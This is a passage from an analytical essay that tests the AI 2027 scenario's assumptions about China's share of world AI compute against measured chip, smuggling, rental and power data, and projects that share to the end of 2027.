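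The subtraction is crude, because the 1.2 million comes from a model of all rented training clusters and the 700,000 from a count of particular sites. Still, 500,000 to 930,000 H100e is a reasonable range for the end of 2025. Here is the whole calculation:

| Included in China's total | China (H100e) | World (H100e) | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases and tracked Chinese chips | 1.2 million | 21 million | 5.7% |
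| Plus smuggled chips | 1.86 million | 21 million | 8.9% |
| Plus untracked Chinese chips | 2.04 million | 21.18 million | 9.6% |
| Plus chips rented abroad | 2.54–2.97 million | 21.18 million | 12–14% |

The last row uses the median smuggling estimate. With the low and high estimates, China's use share ranges from about 10 percent to more than 18 percent. Some chips may be counted as both smuggled and rented, because chips that investigators think went to China could be in a Southeast Asian data centre with Chinese customers.

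ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. Those developers could only have rented the chips or bought smuggled ones. If DePue is right, leading Chinese developers depend on rented chips, smuggled chips or both for important work, but his analysis gives little indication of how many.

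### The same total from different parts

Dean's 13.5 percent for the end of 2024 already allowed for some smuggling and rental, but the measured total for a year later has a different mix:

| | Dean, end of 2024 | Measured, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legally bought or Chinese-made | 9% | 6.5% |
| Smuggled or rented abroad | 4.5% | 5.5–7.5% |
| **Total used by China** | **13.5%** | **12–14%** |

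The difference in legal chips is larger than it looks, because Dean's 9 percent covers only China's four largest technology companies, while the 6.5 percent covers every Chinese company, including Huawei.

Dean was less wrong about 2024. All Chinese companies together probably had 6.5 to 8.5 percent at the end of that year, not counting the untracked designers. The share then fell during 2025, and about a percentage point of the drop came from the US government's decision in April to stop H20 sales. Dean published that same month, so he could hardly have included it.

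The mix matters if China tries to pool its compute in one national project, as *AI 2027* imagines. A project that could draw only on chips inside China would have at most 9.6 percent of the world's compute. Pooling 90 percent of that would give it less than 9 percent, compared with the 12 percent Dean expects for 2027.

### What lower utilisation would subtract

These shares and Dean's forecast are all based on chips' rated speed, so comparing them requires no correction for utilisation. But a given Chinese share delivers less computing in practice if Chinese companies get less work from each chip.

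The clearest case of a chip falling short of its rating is Huawei's Ascend 910C, which did about three quarters of what its rating implies in DeepSeek's tests. If the same discount applied to all 710,000 H100e of Huawei chips, China's total would fall by about 180,000 H100e. Its share of world compute, counting only chips inside the country, would drop from 9.6 to 8.9 percent, which happens to cancel the increase from counting untracked designers' chips. The discount wouldn't apply to most smuggled and rented chips, which are Nvidia's.

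If the same shortfall affected every chip that Chinese companies use, those companies would do only about 10 percent of the world's AI computing with their 13 percent share of compute.

Corvino's demand-side estimate for ChinaTalk puts China's installed stock at 2.8 million H100e. He calculates that China's inference needs 237,000 H100e running continuously. Deployed inference chips are busy about 55 percent of the time in his central case, so inference takes 431,000 H100e. Training takes another 128,000, for a total of nearly 560,000. He gets from there to 2.8 million by assuming that only 20 percent of China's installed chips are operating at any moment.

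That last assumption largely determines the result. If 10 percent of the chips were operating, the stock would be 5.6 million H100e, and if 30 percent were, it would be 1.9 million. Corvino considers the whole range plausible. The lower figure matches the chips inside China and the central figure matches China's chips plus rentals, so we can't tell from his estimate whether China uses 9 or 14 percent of the world's compute.

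American companies also have chips in reserve, in transit or waiting for power. Without a comparable figure for them, it is unclear whether accounting for the 20 percent would lower China's share.

### Why the share is 11.5 percent in gigawatts

In the same ownership data, Chinese companies have just over 5 percent of computing speed but 11.5 percent of electrical power. *Europe 2031* starts its forecast from the power figure. That figure and the 12 percent in *AI 2027* measure different things, so their closeness is not good evidence for the 12 percent.

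Chinese companies' 5.7 percent share of compute and 11.5 percent share of power are consistent if their chips draw a little over twice as much power as everyone else's for the same rated speed. Suppose the world has 1,000 units of compute, of which Chinese companies own 57, and everyone else's chips draw 1 kilowatt per unit. The other 943 units then draw 943 kilowatts. To account for 11.5 percent of all the power, the Chinese-owned chips would have to draw about 123 kilowatts, or 2.15 kilowatts per unit.

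Huawei's data centre at Horinger suggests a similar ratio. Epoch AI estimates that it uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, while Dean allows 1 kilowatt for an H100 in a data centre.

American chips explain a lot of the difference, which *Europe 2031* attributes to less efficient Chinese hardware. Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed to meet the export rules but didn't cut its power use proportionally. The H20's power rating is usually given as 400 watts, and it counts as only 0.15 H100e, so it draws 2.7 kilowatts per H100e, compared with 0.7 for an H100.

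China's 1.5 million H20s would therefore draw about 0.6 gigawatts. The world's chips probably drew about 14 gigawatts at the end of 2025, based on The Decoder's reported ratio of just over 10 gigawatts for 15 million H100e. The H20s would then use more than 4 percent of the world's AI power but provide only about 1 percent of its rated computing speed. They account for roughly half of the gap between 5.7 and 11.5 percent.

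The power figure also omits smuggled and rented chips, which Dean's 12 to 14 percent includes. Adding only the smuggled chips would raise China's share of power to about 14 or 15 percent. The 11.5 percent is close to Dean's number because it leaves out some of the compute China uses and overstates the speed of the rest.

Juijn and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that gigawatts overstate China's share. They chose the unit because they were writing for policymakers who plan power grids and mainly wanted to compare Europe with the United States, two regions that use the same hardware. That is reasonable for their purpose, but we can't use their 11 percent, or their 15 percent for 2031, to confirm a share of computing speed.

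### The world total

Dean forecast 18 million H100e for the end of 2025. Measured totals range from about 17 million in Stanford's *AI Index* to the 20 to 22 million implied by Epoch AI's later work.

Dean's total covers nearly the same chips as Epoch AI's. He started with about 2 million H100e made before 2023 and assumed chips last roughly four years. His yearly production figures for 2023 to 2025 add up to exactly his total of 18 million, so he had in effect retired the older chips by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers.

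Dean's forecast of 18 million H100e was slightly low if chips count when they are sold, and slightly high if they count when they start running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of those were operating, assuming installation takes one quarter.

The delay between sale and use also affects China's share slightly. Removing the last quarter's sales reduces the world total by about 4 million H100e, or a fifth. If China's new chips arrived evenly through 2025, China would lose about 250,000 of its 1.86 million H100e, or a seventh. Its share of working chips would then be 9.5 to 10 percent, compared with 8.9 percent of chips sold.

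Dean's power forecast was much less accurate. He expected the world's AI data centres to need 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025, while *Europe 2031* puts their capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. Doubling the chips' own 14 gigawatts to allow for servers, cooling and other equipment gives a similar figure, 28 gigawatts. Dean apparently assumed too little power per chip, but this doesn't affect shares measured in H100e.

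Using Dean's world total of 18 million H100e would change China's share only slightly, with its 1.86 million H100e making up 10.3 percent instead of 8.9. The real total grew faster than he assumed, which helps explain how China could have at least as much compute as he gave it without exceeding his share. He assumed China had 12 to 14 percent of 18 million, or 2.2 to 2.5 million H100e, and the estimate here is 2.5 to 3 million.

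### American ownership and American territory

Dean's 87 percent for American owners is a forecast for the end of 2027. He put their share at 82 percent at the end of 2024, so a straight line between the two dates gives about 84 percent for the end of 2025.

The measured 72 percent is the share of compute located in the United States, and it covers chips supplied from 2022 to June 2026. The US share was lower in the earlier years. If the world had 7 million H100e at the end of 2024 and 20 million at the end of 2025, about 68 percent of the 2025 stock was in the United States, based on the yearly shares Banyan Hill reports.

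According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the same date, more than the share located in the United States. Even if they had owned every AI chip in the country, they would have needed another 3 percent of the world's compute abroad. But xAI owned about 660,000 H100e, or roughly 3 percent of the world total, so the five companies probably held at least 6 percent in other countries. Errors of a few percentage points in either dataset could change that number a lot, but large American cloud companies do commonly build data centres abroad.

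Adding xAI brings American ownership to 74 percent. Chinese companies' legal chips are a little under 6 percent and smuggled chips another 3. That leaves 17 or 18 percent for everyone else, including American companies such as CoreWeave and all owners in Europe, the Gulf, Japan and India. Epoch AI doesn't divide this group by country, so the American part has to be a guess:

| American part of the remaining compute | Total American ownership share |
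|---|---|
| One third | 80% |
| Half | 83% |
| Two thirds | 86% |

The location data also suggest that American companies owned a share of the world's compute close to the 84 percent on Dean's path, probably in the low 80s. If 68 percent of the compute was in the United States and about 10 percent was in China, about 22 percent was in other countries. American companies would own 79 percent of the total if they owned everything in the United States and half of what was in those other countries, or 83 percent if they owned two thirds of it.

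Most of the difference between the headline figures is in the rest of the world:

| | Dean's ownership shares, end of 2027 | Measured location shares, 2022 to June 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 87% | 72% | −15 points |
| China | 8% | 10% | +2 points |
| Rest of the world | 5% | 18% | +13 points |

American-owned data centres abroad probably explain most of those 13 points. China's two points also come partly from a difference in what is counted, because Dean's 8 percent covers four companies and leaves out most smuggled chips. But the 18 percent in the rest of the world also includes the chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia and Indonesia, and some of those chips may belong to American companies such as Oracle.

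The AI Futures Project's other split (75 percent for the United States, 15 percent for China and 10 percent for everyone else) fits less well. Compared with the shares by location at the end of 2025, China's share is about 5 points too high and the rest of the world's is about 12 points too low. If China's 15 percent was meant to include rented chips, it is only slightly too high.

The table compares the main assumptions with measurements for the end of 2025. Dean's ownership figures are linear interpolations between his shares for 2024 and 2027.

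| Assumption | Assumed | Closest measured figure | Adjustment | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World stock (Dean) | 18 million H100e | 20–22 million sold | One-quarter installation delay gives about 16 million in operation | 2–4 million too low for chips sold, 2 million too high for chips in operation |
| Legal Chinese ownership (Dean) | About 9%, four companies | 5.7%, all companies | Untracked designers bring it to 6.5% | At least 2 points too high |
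| Chinese use (Dean) | 12–14% | 8.9%, with smuggled chips | Untracked designers and rental bring it to 12–14% | None in the central estimate, which could be anywhere from 10% to 18% |
| China's share of AI chips (AI Futures Project) | 15% | About 10% by location | Rental brings it to 12–14% | 1–3 points too high as a use share |
| China's share of power (*Europe 2031*) | 11% | 11.5% in gigawatts | Conversion to H100e gives 5.7% | None in gigawatts, about 5 points too high as a share of computing speed |
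| American ownership (Dean) | About 84% | 71%, five companies | xAI and half of the remaining compute bring it to 83% | About 1 point, well within the uncertainty |
| Ownership in the rest of the world (Dean) | About 8% | 24%, all other owners | Removing American owners and smuggled chips leaves about 9% | About 1 point, well within the uncertainty |

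## Is China on course for the share assumed for the end of 2027?

China is probably not on course to have 12 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2027. Under mid-range assumptions about production, imports and smuggling, chips inside China would make up about 5 percent of the total by then, down from nearly 10 percent at the end of 2025. Chips rented abroad might raise the share that China uses to between 6 and 8 percent. Even under assumptions that nearly all favor China, the share inside the country would only stay near its end-of-2025 level.

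### What 12 percent would take

Dean expects a world total of 100 million H100e at the end of 2027, so China's assumed 12 percent share would be 12 million. China had about 2 million H100e on its territory at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips and chips from all Chinese designers. That stock would have to grow sixfold in two years. The extra 10 million is more than eleven times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

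But the world total will probably be well above 100 million. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. The world added about 14 million H100e in 2025, when its stock roughly tripled to 21 million. At 2.5-fold growth it will add 35 million in 2026 and 88 million in 2027, for a total of 144 million. (Applying the 2.5 to the stock instead gives 131 million.)

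Twelve percent of 144 million is about 17 million H100e. To reach that total, China would need about 12 percent of all the AI compute the world adds in those two years. The United States received 78 percent of new capacity in the first half of 2026, so China would have needed more than half of the remaining 22 percent.

The growth rate could change. It was roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024. The signs aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. If new capacity only doubles each year, the total at the end of 2027 will be 105 million H100e, close to Dean's forecast.

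H100e may also overstate China's share of the world's capacity to run AI agents. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the world's 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The agent measure accounts for memory and communication between chips. If most of the extra growth came from the newest American systems, China's share of agent capacity is falling faster than its share of H100e.

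### A low, a middle and a high case

The projection below starts from the 2 million H100e in China and adds each year's supply. It leaves out rented chips and assumes no chips are retired. All three cases use a world total of 56 million H100e at the end of 2026 and 144 million at the end of 2027.

| Millions of H100e | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| In China, end of 2025 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
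| Chinese-made, 2026 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Legal imports, 2026 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Smuggled, 2026 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| **In China, end of 2026** | **3.3** | **3.9** | **5.1** |
| Chinese-made, 2027 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| Legal imports, 2027 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Smuggled, 2027 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| **In China, end of 2027** | **4.6** | **7.1** | **13.6** |
| Share of world, end of 2025 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
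| Share of world, end of 2026 | 5.9% | 7.0% | 9.1% |
| Share of world, end of 2027 | 3.2% | 4.9% | 9.5% |

The middle case for Chinese production in 2026 uses Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei and assumes Huawei makes 80 percent of the national total. The low case excludes the chips that depend on Chinese HBM, and the high case assumes the other designers match Huawei.

For 2027, the low case has no growth, because new Chinese memory only replaces the exhausted foreign stockpile. The middle case uses McGuire's central figure of two million Ascends and assumes half are the faster Ascend 960. The high case uses his aggressive figure of four million Ascend 950s, equal to two million H100e, and again assumes the other designers match Huawei.

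Even the middle figure is probably too high. Epoch AI thinks that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make only about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, so the rest would need smuggled memory or slower substitutes. Processor dies are less of a problem, since Patel and colleagues conservatively expect SMIC's advanced lines to process 80,000 wafers a month in 2027.

The 2026 total for legal imports is nearly final, since Nvidia had sold China fewer than 100,000 H200s by late October and stopped shipping them in November. Conflicting rules had already made the chip awkward to buy. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that American regulators required Chinese customers to use their H200s inside China, while Beijing told technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations.

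The low and middle cases for 2027 assume that Nvidia fills 5 or 10 percent of China's orders for workstation cards. The high case counts 3 million of those cards, possibly Nvidia's entire output of them for the year, plus all the H200s reportedly held in Hong Kong.

The smuggling figures are guesses based on Epoch AI's estimate of 480,000 H100e for 2025. In the low case, smuggling falls to half that estimate. In the middle case, smugglers move about as many chips as before, but newer ones, so the smuggled compute grows about 1.5-fold a year. In the high case, smuggling stays at 3.4 percent of the world's output despite tighter enforcement.

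China's share falls in the low and middle cases. In the high case it ends where it started, at less than 12 percent of the world total, even though China has more than the 12 million H100e that Dean assumed.

China's starting level has little effect on its share at the end of 2027. If smugglers had moved 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025 instead of 660,000, that share would be only 0.7 percentage points higher. World growth matters more. If new capacity worldwide only doubles each year, China's share is 7 percent in the middle case and about 12 percent in the high case. So chips inside China could reach Dean's percentage, but only if Chinese supply does very well and growth elsewhere slows.

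### Adding rented chips

Dean's 12 percent is the share of world AI compute that China uses, so a fair test has to include the compute it rents. King (2026) argues in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of American cloud compute could already be raising China's compute by more than 60 percent. Adding 60 percent to the middle case would give China 11.4 million H100e at the end of 2027, or 8 percent of the world total. The same increase would put the high case above 15 percent.

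King wrote in May 2026, six months before the US restricted large rentals. If Chinese companies keep only the 1.2 million H100e that ChinaTalk thinks they could rent for training in November 2026, China's share in the middle case is just under 6 percent. To reach 12 percent, they would have to rent about 10 million H100e, more than eight times as much.

### What other forecasters expected

A published forecast put China's 2026 acquisitions at about 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 150,000 to 600,000. In that forecast, legal H200 imports supply about 60 percent, Huawei's domestic production 25 percent, and smuggled chips and Ascends secretly made abroad the rest. The total is 0.8 million H100e if a B300 counts as 2.5 H100s (by 8-bit speed), or 1.2 million if it counts as 3.8 (by TPP).

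That forecast's mix of chips turned out to be very different from China's actual supply. It implies roughly 500,000 to 700,000 H200s, several times what Nvidia delivered. It also implies only 200,000 to 300,000 H100e of Ascends, while Epoch AI now expects 880,000. These two errors nearly cancel, so the forecast total is lower than the middle case mainly because it assumes less smuggling.

McGuire examined what would happen if Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. He calculated that the 2026 sales alone would exceed what China could make for itself in any year until 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the 2026 chips equally, each would get 750,000. That was nearly three times the size of the largest AI data centre at the time of his analysis, but it would now be less than two thirds the size of Colossus 2.

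With those sales included in the middle case and the world total unchanged, China would have 6.8 million H100e at the end of 2026, or 12 percent of the world total. A year later it would have 14.3 million, but its share would have fallen to 10 percent, even if it bought 50 percent more H200s in the second year than in the first. Actual H200 sales in 2026 were about 3 percent of McGuire's figure, but his case still shows roughly how many imports China would need to hold a 12 percent share.

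*Export Controls and the Future of China's AI Compute Capacity* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) projects no significant expansion of China's capacity by 2027 if policy stays the same. In the paper's scenario with tight controls on chips and looser controls on cloud services, capacity grows 65 percent a year and reaches 3.135 × 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 317,000 H100e.

That figure is too low to use as a national total. Ruiloba Portilla starts from 1.9 × 10²⁰, China's total in the 2025 survey of known AI supercomputers, which missed most of the world's capacity. Multiplying that total by 1.65 once gives the published result, so the calculation includes only one of the two years of growth between 2025 and 2027. The paper also credits the growth rate to a 2021 report on chipmaking equipment, an odd source for a trend in AI compute.

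The rate is plausible. Two years of growth at that rate would turn 2 million H100e into 5.4 million, which is between the low and middle cases and gives a share of just under 4 percent. Tom's Hardware reports that the research firm TrendForce similarly expected China's market for high-end AI chips to grow by more than 60 percent in 2026, with domestic suppliers providing about half. Growth of 60 percent still means a falling share when the world's new capacity grows by 150 percent.

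### The argument over Chinese production

Soon after *AI 2027* appeared, critics complained online that its compute forecast ignored Chinese chip production. They pointed to Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, announced a week after the scenario. One participant estimated that Huawei had enough parts for 1.1 million Ascend 910Cs, which would together have as much 16-bit computing power as about 350,000 Blackwells. Combined in a single training system, they could have matched the capacity planned for Stargate's campus in Abilene, Texas, for summer 2026. The same participant thought Huawei would more likely sell them piecemeal, and noted that the processors and memory had come from abroad.

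The forecast's author replied that it had already allowed for domestic production, smuggling and legal purchases. He said CloudMatrix was about half as cost-efficient as what American companies could buy, and that those companies were investing four to five times as much. But he gave China a very serious chance of overtaking the United States in both compute and AI capabilities after 2030, when China might have its own extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and American companies might be short of electricity.

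He also pointed to the AI Futures Project's follow-up post *Why America Wins*, which estimated that CloudMatrix needs about twice the wafer area and twice the memory area of Nvidia's leading system for the same performance. The post expected the disadvantage to grow if Huawei had to rely on Chinese wafers and memory.

The critics' objection to the method was fair, because Dean's production model contains no separate estimate for Chinese factories. They were also right that Huawei would matter. Epoch AI found that it had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of computing power in China. The estimate of 1.1 million 910Cs has held up well, since Epoch AI's figures imply that Huawei should have made about 1.04 million by the end of 2026.

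But a better model of Chinese production would have lowered Dean's forecast, since China makes too little compute to keep a 12 percent share without many foreign chips. CloudMatrix doesn't change that, because it adds no H100-equivalents.

The reply was right about 2027, and the two gaps it described have since widened. At the price Huawei recently quoted, its 950DT does about a sixth as much arithmetic per dollar as Nvidia's B300. For work limited by memory speed, the B300's advantage is still only about twofold, as the author had said of CloudMatrix. McGuire reports that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and cites a Goldman Sachs projection that this ratio will reach nine by 2027. Chinese companies also have less income to spend on chips. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese AI firms earn about a tenth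 as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together.

The prediction for the 2030s is harder to assess, because production data from 2026 are little help in forecasting that far ahead. The AI Futures Project suggested that weak enforcement of export controls could reduce America's lead to nearly nothing by 2030, but that now looks unlikely. Even in Epoch AI's optimistic calculation, Huawei's output in 2030 is less than a fifth of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028, and Chinese versions of the most advanced lithography machines probably won't be ready until after 2030. China could still overtake the US later in the 2030s.

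### A near rival or a distant one

In *AI 2027*, 12 percent of world AI compute makes China a near rival because one project controls almost all of China's share. Dean estimates that at the end of 2027 the leading American company will have 15 to 20 million H100e and the Chinese project about 12 million. The table shows the ratio between the two for smaller Chinese shares. "Pooled" means one project gets 90 percent of China's compute, as Dean assumes. "Not pooled" means the largest company has a quarter of it, roughly its share if China's four big technology companies split the compute equally.

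| China's share of world compute | Pooled project's share | Pooled project relative to US leader | Largest company's share, not pooled | Largest company relative to US leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (Dean) | 11.7% | 59–78% | 3.3% | 16–22% |
| 9% | 8.1% | 41–54% | 2.3% | 11–15% |
| 7% | 6.3% | 32–42% | 1.8% | 9–12% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 23–30% | 1.3% | 6–8% |

China would have a stronger contender if it pooled 5 percent of world compute than if it had 13 percent split among several competing companies.

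The American side of the ratio is roughly on course. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's compute at 386,000 H100e in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is 8 percent of the world's stock, and Dean expected the leading company to have about 9 percent by then. If its compute keeps quadrupling each year, OpenAI will have 27 million H100e at the end of 2027, or 19 percent of the projected world total. A pooled Chinese project in the middle case would have 6.4 million, less than a quarter as much.

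These ratios overstate the leading company's advantage in research if it spends much of its compute on customers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. Dean expects the leading company to cut external use to 13 percent by late 2027. If it still spent half its compute on customers, it would have only 7.5 to 10 percent of world compute left for research. A Chinese project with 6.3 percent of world compute and no customers would then have 63 to 84 percent as much research compute as the leading company, which would make it a near rival again. China would have to stop serving most of its own users to free up that compute.

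Chinese companies show little sign of pooling their compute so far. In the scenario, more than 80 percent of China's new chips go to one site from 2026, but in late 2026 DeepSeek, Huawei, ByteDance and others were still ordering chips and building data centres separately. Epoch AI mentions an unconfirmed report that Huawei's Horinger campus could grow to 50 buildings, but projects only 141,000 H100e there in early 2028. The scenario puts 70 percent of China's compute at Tianwan. In the middle case, that share would be about 35 times the compute projected for Horinger.

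### Which events depend on the ratio

The ratio of China's compute to the leader's probably matters more to how far China trails than to any other part of the plot. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China trails by three to six months through 2028. As an illustration, if research speed grows with the square root of compute, a project with 60 to 80 percent of the leader's compute would fall one to three months further behind in a year, and one with 32 to 42 percent would fall four to five months further behind. A Chinese project that could draw on 7 percent of the world's compute could therefore trail by more than the scenario's six months within a year or two, unless it obtained American secrets.

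China can close that gap by theft, which doesn't require many chips. In the scenario, it steals algorithmic secrets and finished model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). How well American companies protect these doesn't depend on how much compute China has. If China copies the leader's best model, it catches up immediately, at least until the leader's next model.

Compute still limits what China can do with a stolen model. Dean expects the leading company to use about 1 million H100e to run its AI researchers at the end of 2027. In the middle case, China's pooled project could match that with about 16 percent of its compute, or somewhat more without the specialised chips Dean assumes. But the leader would also use 5 to 7 million H100e for experiments, which is about as much as the entire Chinese project has. China could therefore run as many AI researchers as the leader but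 test far fewer of their ideas.

Whether the Chinese government nationalises AI research depends on politics. A lower share of world compute might encourage it to do so, since pooling resources is the quickest way to make up for scarce chips, but the resulting project would be weaker than the one in the scenario.

The American company's progress doesn't depend on China's chips. Dean's milestones for the company, from a superhuman coder in early 2027 to superintelligence at the end of the year, could easily be wrong, but they depend on assumptions about its own compute and algorithms.

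A weaker China would give the leader less reason to hurry, but the leader would still have American competitors. Dean projects that Google will devote 16 percent of world compute to AGI at the end of 2027, which is more than the pooled Chinese project would have even if it reached the assumed 12 percent.
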